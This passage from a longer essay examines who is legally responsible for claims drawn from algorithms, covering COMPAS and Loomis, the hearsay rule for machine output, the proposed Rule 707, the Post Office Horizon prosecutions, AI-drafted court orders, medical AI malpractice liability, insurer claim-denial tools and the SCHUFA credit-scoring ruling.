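The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubts that the notice will make judges usefully sceptical. Judges learn from it that studies have raised questions, but not how serious the questions are. For example, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants who did not reoffend as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, an analysis that Northpointe disputes. Judges who know only that there are "questions" can't tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. They also can't work it out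 themselves if the formula is secret and, as Abrahamson admitted, the state's highest court couldn't understand the tool even with lawyers' help. The comment also predicts that judges will *anchor* on the score, meaning that their own estimates will drift towards the first number they see, even if they know it is unreliable. It would prefer courts to exclude tools with secret methods, or to restrict them until more studies are available.

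The complaint about calibration seems right. Anchoring is harder to assess, since in Dane County seeing a recommendation changed judges' decisions only modestly on average. According to *Judging Risk*, judges use risk assessments in very different ways and disagree about whether to use them at all, so the average may combine some judges who anchor heavily with others who ignore the score.

Even a notice that worked perfectly would address only what the judge believes, not what he says to the defendant. A judge could read all five warnings, give the score less weight, and still tell a man that the software has identified him as a high risk, which COMPAS can't do according to the second warning.

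### A rule about what persons say

The law is stricter about second-hand claims at trial than at sentencing. Loomis argued that COMPAS would have failed the test for scientific evidence at trial, but the Wisconsin court didn't decide whether it would, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

The best-known of these rules is the rule against hearsay. A party generally can't prove that something is true by presenting a statement somebody made outside the courtroom. If a neighbour told a police officer that she saw the defendant running away, the prosecution should normally call the neighbour to testify under oath, so that the defence can cross-examine her. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as an assertion that a *person* intended to make, so a machine's output usually falls outside the rule.

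In a case that Roth describes, border officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and he said that he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had entered coordinates from her GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a digital tack north of the border on its map. The appeals court agreed that the tack was a clear assertion and that it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. But because a program had placed it, the court treated it much like physical evidence, so the prosecution only had to show that it was what the prosecution said it was. The result is odd because the jury would have learned the same thing from a tack placed by hand.

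Courts could still apply the hearsay rule to a machine's output by treating the programmer as the person who made the statement. In 2008, a Delaware court excluded driving times from the website MapQuest as hearsay. Defendants sometimes favour this approach because it would keep the evidence out unless the programmer testified. Roth argues that it misidentifies the source of the statement. When a laboratory's gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample, indicated drugs in a man's blood, the technicians knew only what the machine had printed and could not have confirmed or denied it independently, and its programmers knew even less about that blood.

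She compares them to the professor who trained an expert witness. The professor shaped how the witness thinks and may bear some responsibility for what the witness concludes, but nobody would say the professor testified about the patient. This supports the earlier point that Northpointe didn't make a claim about Loomis just by writing the formula.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives a different reason why the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to artificial intelligence. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That reason seems weak, because nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and that is why the law is suspicious of what he said before he died. The better explanation is that the rule's drafters had human speakers in mind.

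### Testing a source that can't take an oath

Roth thinks courts should ask what the hearsay rule was for rather than extend it to machines. The rule excludes a great deal of useful evidence, and courts turned to instruments partly because human witnesses are unreliable. It exists because a jury may draw the wrong conclusion from a source that is insincere, unclear, forgetful or mistaken. Machines have comparable faults, which she calls "black box dangers". A program may produce falsehoods because of how someone designed it or what it learned, express a result ambiguously, or analyse an event wrongly. Competing expert systems have reached different conclusions from the same scientific evidence, and a jury that has to choose between them is judging their credibility, even if the law doesn't call it that.

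Roth replies to the objection that machines don't think by arguing that a legal category should serve the purpose of the law. If testing a program's credibility helps juries reach accurate verdicts, it doesn't matter whether the program has a mind. Her "machine testimony" is therefore looser than testimony understood as a person's assertion, and someone who accepts Sparrow and Flenady's argument could adopt all of her reforms.

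Many of these would take place before trial. The defence could run the program with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. Someone in Loomis's position could check whether his score would still be high with 6 arrests instead of 12. He could also ask for the program's earlier outputs or, if necessary, its source code. At trial, he could point out inconsistencies in its results, or evidence that the people who built it were biased. Roth also suggests that judges could warn juries about machines that people tend to trust too much, and that the law could require other evidence before a jury convicts on certain kinds of output.

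Courts already hold hearings on whether a scientific method is reliable, but she considers these too lenient. Judges usually admit a program once studies show a low error rate. Developers often run these studies under ideal conditions, while police tend to need the program for difficult samples, such as a degraded mixture of several people's DNA. Researchers can test whether a program correctly detects a person's DNA by using samples whose contributors they know, but it is much harder to check whether the odds it gives for a match are too high.

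A defendant can learn how a program behaves by rerunning it, which may be more useful than anything its designer would say under cross-examination. But rerunning it doesn't give him a person who can retract the claim. Roth accepts that the designer or the person who entered the data may have to testify, but only if the jury couldn't otherwise assess the output.

### A substitute for an absent analyst

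Lawyers often bring a machine's output into court through a human expert, who may be in much the same position as an oncologist repeating an algorithm's flag. Roth warns that such experts can give a "veneer of scrutiny" to a source that nobody has examined. Courts have given more thought to experts who repeat another person's findings than to those who repeat a machine's.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) concerned a man whom Arizona had convicted of drug offences. Rast, the analyst who had tested the substances, didn't testify. The state called a substitute, Longoni, who described her records of the tests to the jury and then gave his "independent opinion" of what each item was. The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant in a criminal trial the right to confront the witnesses against him. Arizona's appeals court found no violation because, in its view, Longoni had repeated Rast's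 statements only to explain the basis of his opinion, not to prove that they were true. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* notes that North Carolina had accepted the same theory.

All nine justices voted to set the decision aside. The Court held that when an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they "provide that support only if true", they come into evidence for their truth. If Rast's notes were wrong, they gave Longoni no reason to identify the substances as he did. The confrontation right covers only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made for use as evidence, and the Court left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast's records were testimonial.

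The first part of this reasoning applies equally to software. Suppose a prosecution expert tells a jury that a bullet came from the defendant's gun, mainly because a comparison program reported a match. The report supports her opinion only if it is true, so she can't say she mentioned it only as background. The trial judge in Loomis's case similarly called COMPAS an instrument that supported his evaluation. The confrontation right wasn't at issue there, but the same logic counts against the idea that he used the score without accepting any of it.

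The second part is harder to transfer, because the right concerns witnesses, and courts have mostly held that a machine isn't one. In an earlier case, *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), New Mexico's highest court had allowed a substitute to present a blood-alcohol report because the absent analyst was a "mere scrivener" who had copied down a machine's result. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact and that he had followed the proper procedure. The defendant therefore had a right to question the analyst about what he had done. Justice Sotomayor added that the state had offered more than a machine's printout, and the Court left open whether the defendant would have had any such right against the printout alone.

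If the confrontation right doesn't cover a program's output, a state can escape it by automating more of the work. The expert in the bullet example couldn't repeat an absent colleague's comparison, but she could repeat the program's. Roth thinks the Sixth Amendment should apply to at least some software used to accuse defendants, especially proprietary programs made for use in court. The state avoids responsibility for an accusation by substituting a program for a witness, and protects the accusation from challenge by keeping the program secret. She compares this to the old practice of convicting people on written statements taken in private, which the framers wanted to end. Since nobody can put a program in the witness box, she would reinterpret confrontation as a right to challenge the source effectively. Welton (2024) answers judges who call this impractical by working out which rights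 would be useful against which kinds of machine.

The argument is strongest where software has replaced a person whom the defence could have questioned, and weaker for a thermometer, which never replaced a witness. Either way, the people who collect a sample or type in a criminal record still make their own statements, and *Smith* may give a defendant the right to question them.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that courts also disagree about whether *Smith* only prevents an expert from telling the jury about an absent analyst's report, or also prevents her from relying on it. Most seem to have chosen the second, stricter reading. Under the narrower reading, an expert could rely on the report without mentioning it and simply tell the jury "it's the defendant's gun", as an oncologist might say "the lesion is malignant" without mentioning the algorithm's flag. The claim would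 sound more like the expert's own, and the jury would know less about where it came from.

### A proposed rule for artificial intelligence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert used sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applied the methods reliably to the case. If the expert uses software, the judge can examine the software too. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if the party presents the output through a technician who only ran the software, or without any witness. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to cover these cases. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the rules committee's example, a malpractice case in which a program's diagnostic report indicates that a doctor missed something.

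The current draft covers output that would count as expert opinion if a human witness gave it. The party offering the output must show that it will help the judge or jury and that it passes the same reliability tests as an expert's opinion. Showing this "ordinarily requires" an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result, though the court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

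A draft note to the rule says that if nobody can explain how a program reached its result, courts should usually find that the party offering the result hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this if an expert describes how developers trained the program and validation studies show that it rarely errs. The committee has taken a middle position in the dispute over opaque software.

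The draft defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people, which includes COMPAS. Under the note, judges should ask whether the program's data represent the population in the case. The lack of a Wisconsin study would have been a reason to exclude the score at a trial under this rule, but at a sentencing hearing it is one of five warnings the judge reads before using the score.

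The draft makes the party who offers an output justify it, though it never says that software makes claims. A prosecutor therefore couldn't present a match and leave the defence to discover what was wrong with the program. This protection is greatest before trial. Once a judge has admitted the output, the draft would let the party show it to the jury without an expert, and the note acknowledges that this would make the output harder to challenge. It suggests that the judge remind jurors that machines make mistakes.

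The rule isn't in force. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish an earlier version for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. Many commenters complained that its phrase "machine-generated evidence" covered too much. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts, and she replied that the law already lets parties do this. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant.

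On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to publish it again yet. It planned to have specialists in technology and law examine the draft at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether courts need the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

### The Post Office's computer records

The British Post Office prosecutions show what can happen when the burden falls on the other side. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its local branches for theft, fraud and false accounting. Its evidence was often a shortfall recorded by Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office repeated the figure in court as money the defendant must have taken. Many defendants could say only that they hadn't taken it and didn't know why Horizon showed a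 shortfall.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in the Horizon accounting system could make money appear to be missing. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate the system's reliability or disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024. Having a person testify had not been enough to prevent these convictions. The Post Office sometimes relied on evidence from a Fujitsu engineer, and a barrister who advised it in 2013 concluded that the engineer had not told the courts about bugs he knew of.

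English law once required anyone who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Post Office branch managers could hardly produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records that would have revealed a bug. The presumption was still in place in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Rule 707 would start from the opposite assumption for the programs it covers.

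### Orders issued in a judge's name

The software in these cases supplied information to a court, but a language model can also draft the court's own decisions. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers noticed serious errors in them. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against a drug company, in an opinion that attributed invented quotations to real cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools, in an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law.

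Wingate at first described his errors as clerical. That October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges about AI use, they wrote that their staff had used chatbots. An intern in Neals's chambers had done legal research with ChatGPT, against the judge's policy, and one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks and that they had since tightened their procedures.

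Neither judge could attribute the claims to the chatbot or an intern. Judges have long issued decisions that their clerks drafted, and a decision binds the parties because the judge's name is on it. Official guidance applies the same principle to AI. Under the guidance for England and Wales, updated in October 2025, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. Interim guidance for the American federal courts, issued in July 2025, holds the people who use AI, and those who approve its use, accountable for all work done with it. It also warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users verify its output.

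This establishes who is responsible for an order more firmly than *Loomis* establishes who is responsible for a score. It works partly because people can check this kind of error. A lawyer who doubts a quotation can look up the case, and the judge can then withdraw the order. If a language model wrote that a defendant was "extremely high risk" and the judge signed it, the judge would be just as responsible for the statement, but neither the judge nor the defendant could look up whether it was true.

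## Who answers for a medical decision that followed an algorithm

A judge answers for an order because it carries his name. A doctor who repeats an algorithm's output also puts her name to it, but a patient who is harmed may be able to sue the hospital and the manufacturer as well as the doctor. The patient has to prove something different against each, and proving that the doctor told him something false isn't enough.

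At the hospital described earlier, about a third of the classifier's flags are correct. Suppose the oncologist there sees a flag on Paul's scan and tells him that the lesion in his lung is malignant. A surgeon removes part of the lung, and the tissue turns out to be healthy. The classifier doesn't flag Victor's scan, and the oncologist tells him it is clear. A year later, another doctor finds a tumour that was on that scan and has since spread.

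### The doctor

In the United States, a patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same elements in German law. To decide whether there was a breach, American jurors choose between experts hired by each side, while a German court usually appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

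Paul has a strong case in either country. A careful oncologist would have ordered a biopsy before sending him for surgery, and the biopsy would have spared him the operation. The oncologist can't excuse herself by pointing to the software, because she would have to show that competent oncologists send patients for surgery because of a software flag alone.

Victor's case is harder. He has to show that a careful doctor would have seen the tumour on the original scan. If it was too faint for that, the oncologist wasn't negligent, even though what she told him was false. A few of the hospital's unflagged patients have cancer, so even careful doctors will sometimes reassure a patient who has it. Victor also has to show that earlier treatment would have helped him, though some American states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival.

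The oncologist is answerable to both men for what she told them, but under negligence law they can get compensation only if her carelessness harmed them. Suing may not get them an explanation either, since far more malpractice suits settle than reach a jury, and a patient can receive a settlement without learning why the doctor said what she did.

### The hospital

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Paul could use this rule of *vicarious liability* once he proved his case against the oncologist. But many American doctors are contractors, so the hospital may deny that she was its employee.

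The hospital itself may also have been negligent. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a hospital can owe its patients a duty of care separate from the doctor's. A hospital might breach that duty by installing a classifier without checking that it worked on its own patients, by ignoring reports of errors, or by giving its oncologists two minutes per scan. This could be Victor's best claim if the hospital, but not the oncologist, knew that the classifier missed tumours like his.

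He would need records to prove it. An administrator quoted in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) said that staff at one group of British hospitals log every AI recommendation and whether anyone overrode it, and that they investigate both the program and the people using it if they see repeated errors. A log like that could show what Victor's hospital knew and how often its oncologist agreed with the classifier.

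### The manufacturer in the United States

Many American states hold manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring proof of carelessness, but a patient suing over an algorithm must show that it counts as a product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that the standard American summaries of the law were written for tangible products, but courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

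Victor also has to show a defect, and a single wrong output doesn't prove one. If the manufacturer said its classifier misses one cancer in ten, a classifier that missed Victor's may have worked as described. He could argue that a lower threshold would have been a safer design, but a lower threshold would also have sent more healthy people for biopsies. He would have a better argument if the manufacturer knew that the classifier performed badly on scans from certain machines and hadn't warned anyone.

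The manufacturer may not even have to warn the patient directly. American courts generally let the makers of prescription drugs and medical devices meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom the courts call a *learned intermediary*. If courts apply the same rule to the classifier, a manufacturer that told the hospital about the false alarms could argue that the oncologist was responsible for telling Paul.

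Courts elsewhere have also tended to hold the doctor responsible. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, reported that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

### The European Union's revised rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which taken literally would have excluded products first sold on the 9th. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May.

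Older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The classifiers that European hospitals already use may therefore remain under the 1985 directive for years, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. Member states must also write the new rules into national law. The German parliament held its first reading of a bill in March 2026, with entry into force planned for 9 December (A&O Shearman, *Germany*, 2026).

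Information is not a product, although software now is, according to a recital of the European Union directive. The EU's Court of Justice had already made this distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. A health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the false advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Paul would similarly need to show that the classifier was unsafe, not only that its flag was false.

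A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, they also have to consider any failure to prevent it. Victor might argue that a cancer classifier is such a product, although nobody is entitled to expect a screening test to find every tumour. Paul might argue that the manufacturer should have foreseen that busy oncologists would read a flag as a diagnosis, and should have displayed how often flags are wrong.

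The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but this is easier than before. Once he has made his claim plausible, the manufacturer has to disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

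A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the doctor was careless too, or by excluding its liability in a contract. But it could still deny that its software caused the harm. The European Law Institute warns that causation may be hard to prove when an output only prompted a human decision, and the directive leaves many such questions to national law. In Paul's case, the manufacturer would say that it sold the classifier to help oncologists choose whom to biopsy, and that Paul lost part of his lung because his oncologist skipped the biopsy.

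The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not ordinary anxiety or purely financial loss, which a false statement can also cause. Suppose the oncologist had told Paul he had cancer and ordered a biopsy, and Paul had spent two weeks in fear and quit his job before the result came back negative. He would probably have no claim against the manufacturer under these rules, but he might have one against the oncologist, because the directive doesn't replace national negligence law.

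A hospital, too, can count as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use. It may also count as one if it substantially modifies a program it bought, which might include retraining a classifier on its own patients' data.

### When the doctor overrules a correct flag

Now suppose the classifier did flag Victor's scan. The oncologist looked at the scan, decided the flag was a false alarm and told him the scan was clear. He can hardly sue the manufacturer, because its software was right. His case against the oncologist depends on the same question as before, whether a careful doctor would have missed the tumour, but he now has a record showing that the classifier alerted her to a possible tumour.

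Most flags at this hospital are false alarms, so an oncologist who dismisses one after a careful look may well be right. But a jury hears only about the flag she was wrong to dismiss, which may make that record seem more damning than it is.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors judge such decisions. They were responding to legal scholars who had predicted that doctors would be safest from liability if they kept to standard care, whatever an AI advised. In March 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, the physician followed or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed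 her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults, and physicians at four German academic hospitals.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
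| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the non-standard dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip.)

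In 2020, participants thought it more reasonable to follow an AI's advice to give five times the standard dose than to reject that advice and give the standard dose. Following the AI raised the average reasonableness rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. In a 2023 experiment, following the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points among Americans. Participants in both experiments rated rejecting advice to give standard care as the least reasonable decision, but in the later one, ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice did not differ significantly. The two experiments recruited people through different companies, so the differences between their results may not reflect a change in attitudes.

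All but one of these ratings are above the midpoint of the scale, so a lower rating doesn't mean that most people would have found the physician liable. Participants also judged a single written story, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. The ratings concern a choice of treatment, whereas Victor's complaint is about a missed finding.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 participants with the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the version about a brain bleed, about 56% of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had worked without AI, 73% if an AI had found the bleed, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants therefore blamed the radiologist only slightly less when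 an AI had made the same mistake than when no AI was used.

Bernstein concludes that a radiologist who misses something an AI found could be in a worse legal position than if she had never used the AI. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to blame the radiologist. Victor's oncologist would therefore want the jury to know how often the classifier raises false alarms.

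In a follow-up published in 2026, mock jurors considered a case in which an AI again flagged a scan and the radiologist again wrongly reported no brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% thought the radiologist was at fault if he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if he had looked at it twice. This gives hospitals a legal reason to adopt something like Kempt and Nagel's rule, under which the doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the program's. But the patient was equally badly off in both versions, and a second look takes time that hospitals hoped AI would save. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

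If doctors expect juries to react this way, some will go along with flags they doubt. An oncologist who never overruled the classifier would avoid Victor's lawsuit, but out of every 1,000 patients, she would send 95 healthy ones for biopsies.

### What professional bodies and clinicians say

The bodies that license doctors hold them responsible for what they do with AI. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing boards, adopted guidance under which a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The physician should be able to justify following a recommendation as well as departing from one. Kempt and Nagel's rule, by contrast, doesn't require reasons when the doctor and the program agree. The UK's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when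 using AI.

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors but doesn't license them, wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and reduce them. If an organisation requires doctors to use a system and this prevents them from limiting the harm, the association wants that organisation to be liable.

Clinicians seem to hold both views. Nouis and colleagues interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at the British hospitals. Of the 40, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes and 23 thought developers or the institution should share accountability, so at least 11 must have agreed with both statements. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" Another feared that patients would blame him rather than the software if it recommended an unnecessary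 invasive test.

These answers are consistent if one person has to explain a decision and several are liable for it. But a clinician may be unable to explain a decision that rests on an algorithm. A senior doctor in the same study asked, if he couldn't see the logic behind an alert, "how do I explain that to my patient?"

*Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey that found a similar division: 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving an AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The wording suggests that some respondents were predicting what the law would be and others were saying what it should be, so the two groups may disagree less than they seem to.

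Patients may also expect the doctor to remain the source of a diagnosis. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2020 and 2021 with 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about a program that might be used in future to rule out heart disease. Eight of the cardiologists and 12 of the patients valued it as a way to clarify or verify the doctor's judgement, though interviewees also expected it to shift responsibility.

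### The moral crumple zone

The British doctors fear becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

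One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand in those conditions, then lost control. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on the automation, which had left them out of practice and then switched off in an emergency.

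Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, think that companies selling medical AI make doctors answer for advice they can't easily check. They discuss IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. An IBM executive described it as making recommendations, not decisions, which leaves the doctor responsible if a recommendation is wrong. Yet a hospital would buy such a system only because it can process information in ways that doctors can't. When a doctor disagrees with it, she can't easily tell whether she has caught an error or missed something herself.

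Smith and colleagues argue that people are responsible for what they do if they act voluntarily and could reasonably foresee the consequences. A company freely chooses to sell its software to hospitals, and can foresee that errors will harm patients. The doctor may have less choice. A national health body might recommend the software, her hospital might buy it, and the hospital, her insurer and her patients might all expect her to use it. Smith and colleagues conclude that the company should share moral responsibility with her, even if the hospital would pay any damages, because a lawsuit can still hurt a doctor's career and personal life, and because a company that never answers for errors has little reason to prevent them.

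The opposing view, which is close to that of the American licensing boards, is that doctors accept this responsibility when they choose to rely on the tool. Smith and colleagues consider a version in which the doctor in charge is at fault if she acts on bad advice, because her job is to collect advice, weigh it and catch mistakes. They reply, as Kempt and Nagel do, that she can't question a program as she can a colleague.

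Expecting doctors to explain an algorithm's output may ask too much, because, as London pointed out, ordinary medicine is often opaque too. In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that hospitals can use opaque programs accountably without being able to explain their outputs. A doctor who knows how often a program is wrong, and for which patients, can decide how far to rely on it. If she lacks that information, or has no real option to ignore the program, she has accepted much less responsibility for the decision.

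The oncologist had more control over what she told Paul than over what the classifier displayed. She could have reported the flag and ordered a biopsy instead of calling his lesion malignant, so it isn't unfair to hold her responsible for what she said. In Victor's case, she comes closer to being a moral crumple zone if the hospital assured her that unflagged scans were safe, gave her two minutes to look at each one and never told her which tumours the classifier tended to miss.

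### A doctor's signature on an insurer's refusal

Doctors also sign decisions for insurers, and two American lawsuits allege that they do so with little or no review.

Cigna uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether it covers the test or procedure on a bill for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, a company doctor can reject the claim along with many others in a batch. In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment, and points out that the review happens after patients have been treated.

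Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California that July. They allege that the company let an algorithm make decisions that their insurance plans reserved for a doctor. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. He did not decide whether the allegations were true, but accepted that, if they were, Cigna might have breached plans that required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary.

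In November 2023, families of patients on UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older Americans, sued the company in Minnesota over its use of nH Predict. This tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility by comparing the patient with earlier ones. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates instead of doctors' judgement to cut off care. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care, and that physicians decide on coverage under Medicare's rules.

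The 90% error rate that the complaint gives for nH Predict is the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals nobody appealed were wrong.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Like the California ruling, this one assessed what the patients had alleged, not whether they could prove it. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence.

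A doctor could check the rule once and properly sign a whole batch of refusals if each letter states only that the plan doesn't cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis. But if a letter states that the test wasn't medically necessary for this patient, she is making a claim about someone whose file she hasn't opened. She has still made the claim, so the patient has a named person to ask for reasons, but she can give none beyond the program's result. The contract claim against UnitedHealth may require a court to decide how much a physician must do before a decision counts as the physician's own.

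## Oversight rules that depend on who makes the claim

UnitedHealth and the families suing it disagree about whether physicians or nH Predict made the decisions. Regulators have to settle similar disagreements in advance because some of their rules apply only when software makes a decision, and others apply only when a professional can't check the software's recommendation. A company's duties can therefore depend on what the person between the software and the patient really does.

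### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase what she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

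Northpointe could say much the same about COMPAS. SCHUFA's answer mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender made the only decision, and an employee took part in it, Article 22 might not apply to anybody.

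In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score could itself be the decision. It found that three conditions were met:

- There was a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
- The decision was fully automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was "profiling", the automated evaluation of a person.
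- It affected her significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

The Court also reasoned that, in practice, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal but usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection". The problem resembles the testimony gap, since each party can refer the person to the other.

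The Court attributed a decision to SCHUFA because of what banks did with the score. It didn't ask who had claimed that OQ was a bad risk, and affecting someone isn't the same as making a claim about them. Still, the ruling requires the company that knows how the score was produced to explain it, which is part of what OQ could expect from someone who had made the claim.

Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give her side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

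### A human who signs at the end

The ruling implies that Article 22 can still apply to a scoring company when somebody else signs the decision, if that person "draws strongly" on the score. If a bank employee refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score can be an automated decision even though the employee formally decides each case.

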